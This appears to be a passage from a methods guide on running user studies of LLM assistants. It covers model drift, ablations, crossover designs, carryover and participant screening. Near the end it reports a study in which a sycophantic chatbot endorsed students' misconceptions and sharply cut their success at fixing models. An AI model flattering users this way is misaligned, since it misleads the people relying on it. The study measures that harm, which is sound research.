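|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 48 of 60 (80%) | 47 of 60 (78%) |
| Mean length | 180 words | 140 words |

The first row rules out severe damage. If the deletion had left the model guessing, the baseline might have answered 30 or 35 questions correctly. But the row doesn't prove that the versions are equally accurate. Assume that both versions got 44 questions right, only the full version got another 4, only the baseline got another 3, and both failed on 9. The approximate 95% interval for the difference, in percentage points, is

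$$100 \times \left(\frac{4-3}{60} \pm 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{4 + 3 - (4-3)^2/60}}{60}\right) = 1.7 \pm 8.6,$$

or about −7 to 10. The gain that the company hopes to find, one question out of 12, is about 8 percentage points. A difference in accuracy that the check can't exclude could therefore produce such a gain by itself, if readers simply copied what the assistant told them. With four times as many questions, the margin would be half as wide. The company should also put the 12 questions from the actual study to both versions several times each, because those are the answers that participants will see.

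The second row shows a confound. The full version's answers are 40 words (29%) longer, so they take longer to read, and they may contain more information and look more thorough. If readers with links score higher, the company won't know whether the links or the extra text helped them.

The company first has to find out what the 40 words are. If they are visible link labels, such as section titles, they are part of the feature. If instead the model makes more claims or quotes passages at length because it was asked to name a passage for each claim, the company can ask for about 150 words in both prompts. It can then repeat the whole check, since shorter answers may also be less accurate.

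A test at equal length is more useful to the company because it can also lengthen the link-free answers. If it had to choose between these two exact versions, the extra length would count as part of the links' effect, since readers of the real product would get the longer answers.

Researchers also need to check that the links in the full version lead to the right passages. If many don't, the study will measure how readers cope with faulty links.

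### When the model changes during the study

The check shows only how the two versions behave on the day it is run. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers change models, safety policies and the infrastructure that runs them without changing the address customers use to reach the service. These changes can lower accuracy, increase refusals or produce output in the wrong format. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed, while designing an experiment, that what appeared to be the same model had begun to refuse more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available.

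Some model names are meant to point to different models over time. Abraham and Bucknall found that the name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases within nineteen months. OpenAI introduced "chat-latest" in May 2026, pointed it to newer models in June, August and October, and tells customers to expect regular updates. Even when a name always refers to the same model, the model's behavior can change. On September 25, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, which could have abruptly improved an assistant that used either model to read charts in a report. OpenAI kept the models' names and advised customers to rerun their evaluations.

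How much an update distorts the result depends on who is exposed to it. In this example, an update raises everyone's score by 0.8 points after the first week, and the true effect of the links is one point. The table shows the difference between the group means under three invented schedules.

| Schedule | Mean with links | Mean without links | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links in week 1, baseline in week 2 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 0.2 |
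| Baseline in week 1, links in week 2 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Half of each group in each week | 8.4 | 7.4 | 1.0 |

Recruiting for both conditions at the same time keeps the comparison fair even if the system changes during the study. But as Paskov and colleagues note, the study then measures the effect of a changing system over a period rather than the effect of one fixed model. ExPerT kept its comparison fair by showing participants both answers to each query together.

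Simultaneous recruitment doesn't help when an update affects the versions differently. If the new model often omits the passage numbers, links disappear from the full version while the baseline works as before. The company would notice only if it had logged the number of links in each answer.

A fixed version of the model, often called a snapshot, is better protection. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer identifiers with a date or version number, but only five document an identifier that customers can use to pin a snapshot. None of the seven that also run a consumer chatbot disclose which snapshot the chatbot uses, so a study should connect to the model through the provider's programming interface. Setting the temperature to zero makes a given model's answers vary less, but it doesn't stop the provider from replacing the model.

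Providers also retire snapshots. *Clarification needed*, a customer's post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a notice that four dated GPT-5 models will shut down on December 10, 2026. ExPerT's main study used "chatgpt-4o-latest", which OpenAI scheduled for removal from its API on February 16, 2026, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model*. The follow-up used a newer model. Before choosing a snapshot, a company should check that it will remain available throughout the study, with time to spare for repeating sessions.

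An open-weight model, which anyone can download, solves the problem only if the researchers run their own copy. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly monitoring of 189 hosted models at 10 providers for more than four months. The method detected 37 likely changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. At that average rate, a one-month study would have about a 1 in 20 chance of encountering a change. The monitoring is very cheap, but it relies on the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, which aren't available for some models, including GPT-6 Astra.

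Researchers can always repeat their own questions. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of drift between one version of a system and the next:

$$D = \Pr[g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)]$$

Here $x$ is a request, and $g$ is the type of outcome, such as an answer or a refusal. $D$ is the share of requests for which the outcome type changes. The company could rerun its 60 questions every morning and count these changes. It should first run them twice on the same day to see how many outcomes differ by chance. If 3 of 60 normally change and one morning 15 do, the model has probably changed. The measure misses answers that go from right to wrong without changing type, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness as well.

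For every answer, the log should record the time, the model identifier that the provider returned, the full prompt, the settings and the actual delay. The company can then separate sessions before a change from those after it. The company cannot prove from the log which model the provider ran, and Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets outsiders verify this.

### Features that overlap

An ablation measures what a feature adds to the rest of the product, which may differ greatly from what the feature could do alone. Suppose the invented assistant could also display a short quotation from the source under each answer. The table gives readers' average scores, in percent, for all four combinations of the two features.

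| | Without quotations | With quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Without links | 50 | 60 |
| With links | 60 | 62 |

Removing the links from the assistant that has both features lowers the score by 62 − 60 = 2 points. Adding them to the bare assistant raises it by 60 − 50 = 10 points. Both results are correct. They differ because links and quotations each let readers check a claim, so readers who have one get little from the other. Statisticians call this an interaction, and its size here is 2 − 10 = −8 points.

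A company that removed each feature in turn would find a loss of 2 points each time. It might conclude that neither feature matters, drop both, and lose 12 points. If it instead added each feature separately to the bare assistant, it would expect a combined gain of 20 points but get only 12. Features can also depend on each other. A link is useless if the report viewer can't open at the right passage, so removing either the links or that function would eliminate the whole benefit.

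*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tests an interface that helps people judge which of two LLM answers is better. The interface splits both answers into separate claims, ranks the claims by relevance, and links similar ones across the two answers. In the main study, with 160 participants, it made judgments about 5% more accurate but 18 seconds slower. An ablation of ranking and linking, with 36 participants, found that ranking helped people focus on the key information and linking reduced the effort of comparing. The two features seem to help in different ways, so they may overlap less than links and quotations would, but confirming this would require testing all four combinations.

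*Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision* tested all four combinations of two systems and two underlying models, which the forecasting experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues did not. A study with human participants can use this design without recruiting more people. If the company put 12 of its 48 participants in each of the four groups, it could still compare 24 people with links to 24 without, and it would estimate the links' average effect as precisely as before. But on the 12-question test, with a standard deviation of 2.0 in each group, the interval around the interaction would be about ±2.3 points, twice as wide as the one around the average effect.

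A component's measured benefit can also depend on the tasks. *Semantic Feature Analysis* reports that having an agent's own model, rather than another model, write its corrective instructions added 12.6 points on one benchmark and made practically no difference on another. The links could likewise help with questions that require checking a figure but not with those the assistant reliably gets right.

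To decide about the links, the company needs to measure the loss from removing them, not the gain from adding them to a bare assistant. If it later removes another feature that helps readers check claims, it will have to measure the links' value again.

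## One version per participant or both

Once the invented company has built both versions of its assistant, it has to decide whether each participant will use one or both. In a between-subjects design, each participant uses one version, and the company compares two groups of people. The spreadsheet study by Liu and colleagues used this design, with 12 people in each group. In a within-subjects design, also called a crossover design, each participant uses both versions in turn, and the company compares each person's two scores. The order usually varies between participants.

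A within-subjects design needs fewer people because a strong reader raises the average of both versions equally. But participants carry what they learned from the first version into the second, which can badly distort the result.

### The gain in precision

Suppose $N$ people take part and scores have variance $s^2$ (the square of the standard deviation). Let $r$ be the correlation between a person's two scores, which is 0 if one score doesn't help predict the other and near 1 if people who do well with one version reliably do well with the other.

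In a between-subjects design, each mean comes from $N/2$ people, so its variance is $s^2/(N/2)$. The groups are independent, so the variance of the difference between the means is the sum of the two:

$$\frac{s^2}{N/2} + \frac{s^2}{N/2} = \frac{4s^2}{N}.$$

In a within-subjects design, each person supplies a difference between two scores. Its variance is $s^2 + s^2 - 2rs^2 = 2s^2(1-r)$, because whatever the two scores share drops out when we subtract one from the other. Averaging over $N$ people gives

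$$\frac{2s^2(1-r)}{N}.$$

Dividing the second result by the first gives $(1-r)/2$, the fraction of the between-subjects design's participants that a within-subjects design needs for the same precision. The table applies this to the company's 48 participants and standard deviation of 2.0. For comparison, the interval in the between-subjects design is ±1.16 questions.

| Correlation between a person's two scores | People needed, relative to between subjects | 95% interval with 48 people |
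|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | ±0.82 |
| 0.25 | 37.5% | ±0.71 |
| 0.5 | 25% | ±0.58 |
| 0.7 | 15% | ±0.45 |

Even with no correlation, the within-subjects design needs only half as many people, because each person supplies two scores. But each person also has to answer 24 questions instead of 12. If the company has time for only 12 questions per person, six with each version, each score becomes noisier. Provided that all questions are about equally informative, the within-subjects design then needs $1-r$ times as many people as a design with one version per person, where $r$ is still the correlation between two 12-question scores. That is half as many people at a correlation of 0.5 and the same number at a correlation of 0.

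*The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments* (Kitchenham, Madeyski and colleagues) calculated the correlation for 35 software engineering experiments with 930 participants in total. The average was between 0.2 and 0.3, depending on the method. Larger experiments gave steadier values but not clearly higher ones. For survey experiments, *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) found a similar median of 0.27 for a closely related measure across 30 published outcomes.

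The researchers had expected more, because programmers are supposed to differ greatly in skill and a skilled programmer should do well with either method. They suggest that the participants, mostly students with the same training, may have been too alike, or the tasks too simple for skill to matter. People may also have had too little practice with the methods, or learning the first method may have helped some people with the second and hindered others. Kitchenham and colleagues can't say which explanation is right. Most of the experiments were their own, since few other researchers publish their data.

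A correlation of 0.5 is therefore optimistic for planning. At 0.5, a within-subjects study needs 12 people to match a between-subjects study of 48. At 0.25 it needs 18, which is still a large saving. An assistant might lower the correlation further if it helps weak readers most, because their scores would then depend less on their own ability. A small pilot won't estimate the correlation precisely. When Kitchenham and colleagues ran simulations with 20 people and a true correlation of 0.25, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.2, and 13% of them were negative.

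A low correlation may also be a sign that the first method interferes with the second, a problem that more participants won't fix.

### Practice, fatigue and carryover

People may do better in the second half of a session because they are used to the questions, or worse because they are tired. These practice and fatigue effects would occur even if everyone used the same version twice. Carryover is an effect of the particular version a person used first. For example, a reader who spent half an hour clicking on links may keep checking claims against the report after the links disappear.

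Varying the order deals with practice and fatigue but only partly with carryover. To see why, let $b$ be the average score with the baseline in the first half and $\tau$ the true benefit of the links. Let $p$ be the combined effect of practice and fatigue on the second half, $c_F$ the carryover from the full version and $c_B$ the carryover from the baseline. Half the participants start with each version. For those who start with the full version, the average difference between the full version and the baseline is

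$$(b + \tau) - (b + p + c_F) = \tau - p - c_F.$$

For those who start with the baseline, it is

$$(b + \tau + p + c_B) - b = \tau + p + c_B.$$

Averaging the two gives

$$\tau - \frac{c_F - c_B}{2}.$$

The practice effect $p$ cancels out because it counts against the links in one order and in their favor in the other. Carryover cancels out only if it is equally large after both versions. Otherwise, the estimate is off by half the difference between the two carryover effects.

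In this invented example, the true benefit is 1.0 question and practice adds 0.5. Carryover adds 1.2 questions after the full version, because readers learn from it to check claims, and 0.2 after the baseline, because they learn a little about the report's layout.

| Order | First half | Second half | Full version minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version first | 8.0 | 7.0 + 0.5 + 1.2 = 8.7 | −0.7 |
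| Baseline first | 7.0 | 8.0 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 8.7 | 1.7 |
| Average | | | 0.5 |

The study finds half the true benefit. In the second half of the study alone, the links appear to have no effect. Both groups score 8.7 because the people now without links had them earlier.

Adding participants makes this worse in one sense, because the company becomes more confident in a wrong answer. With 48 people and a correlation of 0.5, the interval around the estimate runs from about −0.1 to 1.1 and barely includes the true value. With 192 people, it runs from about 0.2 to 0.8 and excludes the true value.

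The bias can also go the other way. Readers without links have to search the report themselves, and may learn it better than readers who jump straight to the right passage. If the two carryovers were swapped, the estimate would be 1.5 questions. A similar effect is plausible for assistants that do most of a task for the user. In the programming study by Bergh and colleagues, students who had used ChatGPT remembered less about their solutions than those who had searched the web.

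Researchers often ignore carryover. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024) reviewed 67 experiments whose publications all cited the same guidelines on analyzing crossover designs. Only two of the experiments (3%) included carryover in their statistical model. Some researchers claimed that the design itself had dealt with threats like carryover. Researchers who don't cite the guidelines probably do no better.

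The two halves also need different tasks, and the sets of tasks may not be equally hard. If everyone used the full version on the easier set, the links would get credit for it. *PrivacyMotiv* (2025), a test of an LLM tool that helps designers find privacy problems in apps, shows the usual remedy. Each designer reviewed one app with the tool and another with a method of their own choice. Random assignment to four groups covered every combination:

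| Group | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Own method, app A | Tool, app B |
| 2 | Tool, app A | Own method, app B |
| 3 | Own method, app B | Tool, app A |
| 4 | Tool, app B | Own method, app A |

Each app appears equally often with each method and in each half, so a difference in difficulty between the apps cancels out. Carryover doesn't cancel out, because a designer who has seen what kind of problem the tool points out may look for the same kind in the next app when working without the tool.

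### Assistants that leave something behind

New tasks prevent participants from reusing their answers, but participants often carry over a way of working from the assistant. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (Ho and Min, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that improves people's problem solving in one session and permanently changes how they approach later problems. They could use what they had learned on new problems in the second session.

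Carryover is likely when an assistant

- explains its reasoning or teaches a subject;
- shows people a procedure that they can follow without it, such as checking a source or splitting a task into steps;
- teaches them how to word requests, if both versions have a chat window;
- makes them familiar with material that they will need again.

The last point applies to the invented company if both sets of questions are about the same report. A second report would solve that part of the problem, but readers would still carry over the habit of checking claims.

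*LearnMate^2* (2026) illustrates the dilemma. The researchers compared an assistant that personalizes online courses, with features such as individual study plans, to ordinary online learning supported by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each of the 24 participants used both, and the researchers varied the order and the course materials. They justified the sample size by arguing that a within-subjects design gives acceptable statistical power. With 24 people, a between-subjects comparison would indeed have been very imprecise. But someone who has just worked with a good study plan can ask Gemini for a similar one, even for a different course. If that happened, the study would have underestimated the benefit of the new assistant.

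When researchers study learning, carryover is what they want to measure. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an August 2026 experiment in which participants practiced fraction arithmetic on ten problems and then took a test without AI. During practice, some had an LLM assistant, some had none, and others had the assistant plus feedback on their own thinking, a reward, or both. The test measured the carryover from each kind of practice. Participants could not unlearn what they had practiced, so each could be in only one condition.

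Medical researchers often handle carryover with a washout period, a break long enough for the first drug to leave the body. This works less well for a useful technique because, as Frattini and colleagues note, participants would have to unlearn what they had been taught. Only three of the 67 experiments that Frattini and colleagues reviewed had such a break. Two of these gave its length, which was 30 minutes in one and a day in the other. Kitchenham and colleagues add that better training in the first method is more likely to affect how participants learn the second. A break is still useful against fatigue.

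### Always starting with the baseline

If the full version is the one participants learn from, an obvious solution is to have everyone use it last. *RELAY* (Chan, Han et al., 2026) did this in a study of plain-language summaries of medical research. Fifty people without medical training each read summaries of six studies. For the first three, they read a summary written by experts, which was the static condition. For the other three, they asked a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 at least three questions and then read a new summary based on the conversation.

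The researchers chose this order because using an LLM might teach people skills that would help them later with static summaries, while reading static summaries was less likely to have a similar effect. Average comprehension scores rose from 9.03 in the static condition to 9.83 in the interactive one, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.21 to 1.39. Of the 50 participants, 27 did better in the interactive condition and 13 did worse.

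But with a fixed order, nothing cancels the effect of practice. In the invented example, the company would estimate $\tau + p + c_B = 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7$ questions. It would avoid the large carryover from the links but count practice and the baseline's carryover as benefits of the links. The error would be 0.7, which is larger than the 0.5 from varying the order. If fatigue outweighed practice, the fixed order would make the links look worse than they are.

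Chan and colleagues looked for signs of practice and fatigue, though they acknowledge that they can't completely rule out either. If people were steadily improving with practice, their scores should have risen from one summary to the next within each condition. They found no consistent upward trend among the three static summaries and no significant effect of position among the three interactive ones, but scores jumped by 0.70 at the switch between conditions. This pattern suggests that the interactive condition had a real effect, though with 50 people and three summaries per condition, the study could have missed a modest practice effect. Stages of the study were a median of three days apart, which should have reduced fatigue.

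Participants also drop out of long studies. In this one, 83 completed the first stage, 68 the second and 50 the third. The comparison uses the same 50 people in both conditions, so it doesn't compare people who stayed with people who left, but the result may not apply to the 33 who left. A group that read static summaries all six times would have shown how much scores change with practice alone.

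### The case for within-subjects designs

Political scientists have argued for years about whether the gain in precision is worth the risk of bias. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) argues for measuring participants repeatedly. Across six studies, these designs tended to give the same results as the standard between-subjects design, with much greater precision.

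*Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) tested this claim on 13,163 adults in the United States by repeating six well-known survey experiments and randomly varying the design of each. Three were within-subjects experiments. In one, people said how much they supported government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor". Repeated measurement made the estimated effects consistently smaller, by roughly 20% according to Liu and Zhang. Jordan and colleagues still recommend repeated measurement because the gain in precision usually outweighs such a small bias. A later version, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, recommends it for "many" applications rather than "most".

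The same reasoning works for the invented company. With 48 people, the between-subjects estimate has no bias but typically misses the truth by 0.58 questions (the square root of its variance). The within-subjects estimate, at a correlation of 0.5, has a variance of only 0.083, to which we add the square of its bias. In the example with carryovers of 1.2 and 0.2, the typical error is $\sqrt{0.083 + 0.5^2} = 0.58$, exactly the same. In general, the within-subjects design is more accurate on average as long as the difference between the carryovers is smaller than

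$$2\sqrt{\frac{2s^2(1+r)}{N}},$$

which is 1.0 question for 48 people and 0.5 for 192. A small study can tolerate more carryover because its random error is larger anyway. However, the confidence interval reflects only the random error, so readers of the results won't see the bias.

Survey questions are also an easy case, because reading the word "welfare" doesn't teach anyone a skill that helps them answer the next question better. The 20% figure is therefore weak evidence about an assistant that changes how people work.

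Liu and Zhang defend within-subjects designs on more general grounds. They specify that the usual estimate requires only that carryover be equal, on average, after the two conditions, so it can be nonzero and can vary from person to person. Their formula is the one derived above, with the difference taken in the opposite direction.

Comparing the benefit in the first half with the benefit in the second is a weak check of this condition. Liu and Zhang show that, under plausible conditions, it has less power (chance of detecting an effect that exists) than a test of the treatment effect using the first half alone. For the invented company, the interval around the difference between the carryovers would be about ±2 questions. A true difference of 1.0, enough to halve the estimated benefit, would be significant only about one time in six.

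It is also a mistake to use this check to choose the analysis, keeping both halves if it shows no difference in carryover and only the first half if it does. In simulations based on the welfare experiment, intervals chosen this way should have contained the true effect 95% of the time. They did so 92% of the time when carryover was equal, and 43% of the time when it differed by 0.19 on the three-point scale.

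Instead, Liu and Zhang ask researchers to explain why carryover should be about equal, and to report how unequal it would have to be to overturn the result. Suppose that the company finds a benefit of 1.0 question with a standard error of 0.29. The result stops being significant if carryover from the baseline exceeds carryover from the full version by

$$2 \times (1.0 - 1.96 \times 0.29) \approx 0.86 \text{ questions}.$$

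If the company believes that the links teach more than the baseline does, it can expect the bias to work against the links, so the bias wouldn't explain a positive result. A result near zero would be much harder to interpret. In eight papers that Liu and Zhang examined, the estimated carryover difference averaged 0.35 times the effect, and a difference of 1.17 times the effect would have been needed to remove statistical significance. These figures support conclusions about the direction of an effect more than about its size.

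*Principled analysis of crossover designs* (Jiang and Ding, 2026) shows that with two orders and no assumption about carryover, researchers can estimate without bias only the effect in the first half. If there is no carryover, they can also estimate the effect in the second half. To combine the halves into a single, more precise estimate, they must further assume that the effect is the same in both. That assumption would be false if, for example, the links helped tired readers more than fresh ones.

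Even in the first half, participants' expectations about the second can distort the results. A participant who knows that the second version will provide links may put less effort into searching by hand, so the company shouldn't tell participants in advance what that version offers.

Ho and Min are the most skeptical of within-subjects designs. They recommend using one to estimate an average effect only when practical limits force researchers to, for instance because the people they need are rare. One of their concerns is that the first condition can change who remains for the second. If readers who struggle without links go home at the break, the groups in the second half are no longer comparable, even though they were formed at random.

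All of these authors accept that the first half alone is a valid between-subjects experiment. If a company randomizes the order and finds the second half unusable, it can still analyze the first, with 24 people per version and the full variance of $4s^2/N$, and it loses only the time spent on the second half. This fallback is weaker if the company has split its 12 questions between the halves, because six questions measure each person less precisely than 12.

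### Choosing a design

The choice depends mainly on what a participant takes away from the first version.

1. If learning is the outcome, or the assistant is supposed to teach people something, use a between-subjects design.
2. If one version may change how people work with the other, use a between-subjects design unless there is a good reason to expect equal carryover in both directions.
3. If people do the task in the same way with both versions and the effect ends when the version changes, use a within-subjects design with varied order and varied task sets. Different response delays are a likely example. Some studies of software developers even randomize the version for each task.
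4. If carryover is uncertain but a second half costs little, randomize the order, collect both halves, and make the first half the main analysis. Fix this before seeing any data.

The third rule follows Kitchenham and colleagues, who consider crossover designs much less risky for comparing working conditions, such as background noise, than for comparing methods that people have to learn.

A pilot can test for carryover if some participants keep the same version throughout. Jiang and Ding show that four groups are enough to estimate it, and Ho and Min propose much the same design, in which chance assigns the version again before the second half. With the earlier invented numbers, the average scores would be:

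| Order | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Full version, full version | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Full version, baseline | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| Baseline, full version | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| Baseline, baseline | 7.0 | 7.7 |

The second and fourth groups both use the baseline in the second half, after the same amount of practice. They differ only in what they used before, so the gap of 8.7 − 7.7 = 1.0 question is the difference between the two carryovers. The first and third groups give a second estimate of that difference, 9.7 − 8.7 = 1.0 question.

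Such a pilot is imprecise. With 40 people, ten in each group, the interval around the average of the two estimates is about ±1.3 questions. The within-subjects design stops being worthwhile at a difference of 1.0, so even a pilot that found no carryover couldn't rule out a harmful amount. Narrowing the interval to ±1.0 would take about 64 people, more than the company plans to recruit for the study itself. A pilot of that size makes sense only for a company that will run many similar studies.

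A smaller pilot can still reveal obvious carryover, especially in what people do. The company could log how often participants open the report to check a claim after the switch to the baseline. If those who previously had links check six claims on average and those who never had them check two, the habit has carried over, regardless of their scores. Similar numbers would be some evidence against this kind of carryover, but people may still have learned something that the log doesn't record.

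The links fall under the second rule. Readers who use them may learn to check claims, while readers who search without them may learn the report's contents, and the company has no reason to think the two effects are equal. It therefore gives each participant one version, with 24 people per version, and accepts an interval of ±1.16 questions where a within-subjects design might have given ±0.58.

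## Screening participants and forming matched groups

Because each participant uses only one version of the assistant, the invented company needs two groups of similar ability. It can give everyone a screening test beforehand to see how they differ, then use the results to form the groups. Researchers also use screening tests to turn people away, which is a separate decision with its own drawbacks.

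### What to measure

How well someone does with an assistant may depend on their knowledge of the subject, skill at the task, and experience with AI. In the invented study, these are knowledge of the report's field, skill at finding information in long documents, and practice at asking a chatbot questions.

*GLAT* (2024), which introduces a 20-question test of knowledge about generative AI, compared several such measures. The researchers recruited 83 students from medicine, nursing and other healthcare fields so that all of them would be familiar with the setting. The students first took the AI test and a short chart-reading test, and rated their own skill with ChatGPT. They then interpreted charts of nurses' teamwork, first alone and then, with new data, with the help of a chatbot running on GPT-4o. The table shows the change in the chatbot-assisted score, in standard deviations, associated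 with a one-standard-deviation rise in each measure when the other three stay the same.

| Measure | Change in assisted score |
|---|---|
| Chart-reading test | 0.32 |
| AI knowledge test | 0.22 |
| Score on the task without AI | 0.10 |
| Self-rated skill with ChatGPT | −0.16 |

Only the first two are statistically significant. The score without AI predicted surprisingly little, given that the task was nearly the same. The chart-reading test may already have measured much of the same skill.

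Experience with AI can also affect how much participants benefit from the assistant. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected people who had never used generative AI to benefit little, because they wouldn't know how to use it, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning. A study of people new to AI may therefore be a poor guide to how much the assistant helps regular users.

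### Tests and self-ratings

People's ratings of their own general skill with AI don't seem to be a good substitute for a test, though they are quicker to collect. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies in which a total of 2,765 people both rated their own AI literacy and took a test of it. The average correlation between ratings and test scores was 0.055 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.16). All three studies came from one research program and used the same family of questionnaires, so other questionnaires might do better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their AI skills also did not predict how well they did on a science task with an LLM.

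Self-ratings can be more informative when they concern something narrow and recent. Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Access*, asked students in a statistics course how well they understood each topic they had just studied. The ratings correlated at 0.62 with the students' scores on the quiz for that topic.

The company should test participants' subject knowledge and reading skill. To measure AI experience, it could ask how often they used a chatbot in the past week, which is easier to answer accurately than how good they are with one. It could also use a ready-made test. Verí describes one with 12 questions, on which the median score among 2,131 German-speaking adults was 8. But such a test measures knowledge, and someone who knows a lot about AI may still trust it too much.

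### Writing a short test

In this example, the company's 10-point test has six questions on an extract from a different report and four on basic terms in the field. People answer the questions on the extract without AI.

A test that nearly everyone passes is useless for forming groups. If 40 of 48 people score 9 or 10, the company can't tell the good readers among them from the average ones. To choose questions, the company can look at the share of people who answer each one correctly and how much more often strong test-takers do so than weak ones. *GLAT* started with 25 questions and dropped five that separated strong and weak test-takers poorly. One of the five had about 25% correct answers, the rate expected from guessing among four options. On the remaining questions, the share of correct answers ranged from 25% to 90% and averaged 67%. The test was still most precise for people somewhat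 below average and less precise for the most knowledgeable, so it would be a poor fit for a study of AI professionals.

The company can try its questions on 20 people who won't be in the study and split them into a top ten and a bottom ten by total score. A question that nine of the top ten and four of the bottom ten answer correctly is worth keeping. If all 20 answer it correctly, it doesn't help separate high scorers from low scorers. If five of the top ten and six of the bottom ten answer it correctly, its wording is probably unclear. These counts are rough but enough to catch the worst questions.

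The test also must not give away the tasks. Questions about the report used in the study would teach people some of the answers, so the company takes its extract from a different report. Questions about AI can also hint at how to do the tasks. One question in *GLAT* describes an AI-written summary of a research paper and asks what to do next. The correct answer is to check the summary against the paper. In the invented company's study, this question would remind both groups to check the assistant's answers, which is what the links are supposed to make easier. Asking how often people use chatbots is much less likely to do this.

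If people take the test at home, some may have an LLM answer it. In *Weak Programmers Need Not Apply, LLMs Welcome!*, Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026) gave five LLMs six questions that researchers widely use to check whether survey respondents can program. All five models answered five of the questions correctly, and three also got the sixth right. Naiakshina, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Methods for Developer Screening in Rapidly Evolving AI Contexts* that putting the questions into images no longer helps. In their experiment with 74 people, questions played as audio under a time limit still screened out non-programmers who used ChatGPT, but this may stop working too. It would be simpler for the company to supervise the test.

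### Excluding people or balancing groups

Researchers can use the same screening score to exclude people from a study and to balance the groups. Balancing affects only which version each participant gets, not who takes part.

Excluding people makes sense when they couldn't do the task with either version. In one survey that Ryan and colleagues describe, 96 of 129 respondents from a professional recruitment service failed programming tests. Data from such people would mostly add noise to a study of programmers.

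A filter can also remove people who belong in the study. Ryan and colleagues re-examined a survey in which they had excluded 86 of 1,048 people who said they coded regularly. They estimated that up to 86% of those excluded were genuine developers. Fifty-one of the 86 had failed a question written in a C-like notation that someone who works in Python or SQL might never encounter, so the filter may have removed some kinds of programmers more than others.

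Even an accurate filter limits the result to people who pass it. Imagine that the links add 2 questions for the weakest quarter of readers, 1 for the middle half and nothing for the strongest quarter, who check claims anyway. The average benefit is

$$0.25 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0 = 1.0.$$

If the company excluded the weakest quarter, it would find an average benefit of (0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0) / 0.75 = 0.67 questions. If it excluded the strongest quarter, it would find 1.33. Neither figure would be correct for the company's customers as a whole, though each would be correct for the people tested.

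*SRLAgent* (2025), which tested an assistant that teaches study skills, deliberately used a narrow sample. The researchers recruited 45 first-year students at a Chinese university who said they needed academic support, and screened them for earlier experience with LLM agents so that they would start with similar knowledge. They then randomly assigned each student to one of three conditions. The narrow sample makes the conditions easier to compare, but the result may not apply to students who already study effectively or know LLM agents well.

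Researchers can also use a screening test for purposes other than screening participants or forming matched groups. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Twenty-four undergraduates tried to fix two faulty machine learning models, one with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and the other with one that corrected them. On average, they achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one.

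To take part, the students only had to say that they knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. They then answered five multiple-choice questions and said how confident they were in each answer. They got 2.95 right on average, and scores ranged from 1 to 5. Bo and colleagues used these results to show that most participants were not experts, and included the results as a control variable in the analysis. They didn't use the scores to exclude anyone or assign conditions. Balancing was less important because each student used both chatbots.

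The quiz was of little use as a control variable because it did not significantly predict how accurate students' final beliefs about the faulty models were. Students' beliefs about the same models before they used the chatbot were a significant predictor. A test closer to the task therefore predicted better, but such a test is also more likely to reveal something about the study to participants. Sycophancy also seemed to do less harm to the beliefs of students who often used AI in daily life. This finding is tentative because the study had 24 participants, but it is a reason to record AI use.

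### How far chance can unbalance groups

Suppose that chance alone divides people into two groups of $n$. If we measure screening scores in standard deviations, the gap between the two group means is zero on average, but it varies from one draw to the next with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

The table gives this typical gap and the probability that the gap exceeds half a standard deviation, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

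| People per group | Typical gap | Chance of a gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.41 | 22% |
| 24 | 0.29 | 8% |
| 50 | 0.20 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.14 | under 0.1% |

Random assignment produces such a gap more than one time in five when each group has 12 people, as in the spreadsheet study by Liu and colleagues. With 24 people per group, as in the invented company's study, it does so about one time in twelve.

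The better the screening score predicts the outcome, the more an imbalance between the groups distorts the result. If the two correlate at 0.6, a gap of 0.5 standard deviations in screening scores creates an average gap of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 standard deviations in the outcome. On the company's 12-question test, where a standard deviation is 2 questions, that is 0.6 questions. The true benefit of the links is 1.0 question, so the company would on average measure a benefit of 1.6 questions if the group with links had the better readers, and 0.4 if the other group did.

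A correlation of 0.6 is high for one short test. In *GLAT*, all four measures together explained 32% of the variation in assisted scores, or a correlation of √0.32 = 0.57. If the correlation were 0.3, the shift would be half as large and balancing would help less.

The usual confidence interval already allows for this kind of luck. But balanced groups can give a more precise answer from the same 48 people if the analysis also accounts for the screening scores.

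People also differ in many ways. If the company compared the groups on five unrelated characteristics, the chance of a gap of more than half a standard deviation on at least one would be $1 - 0.917^5$, or about 35%.

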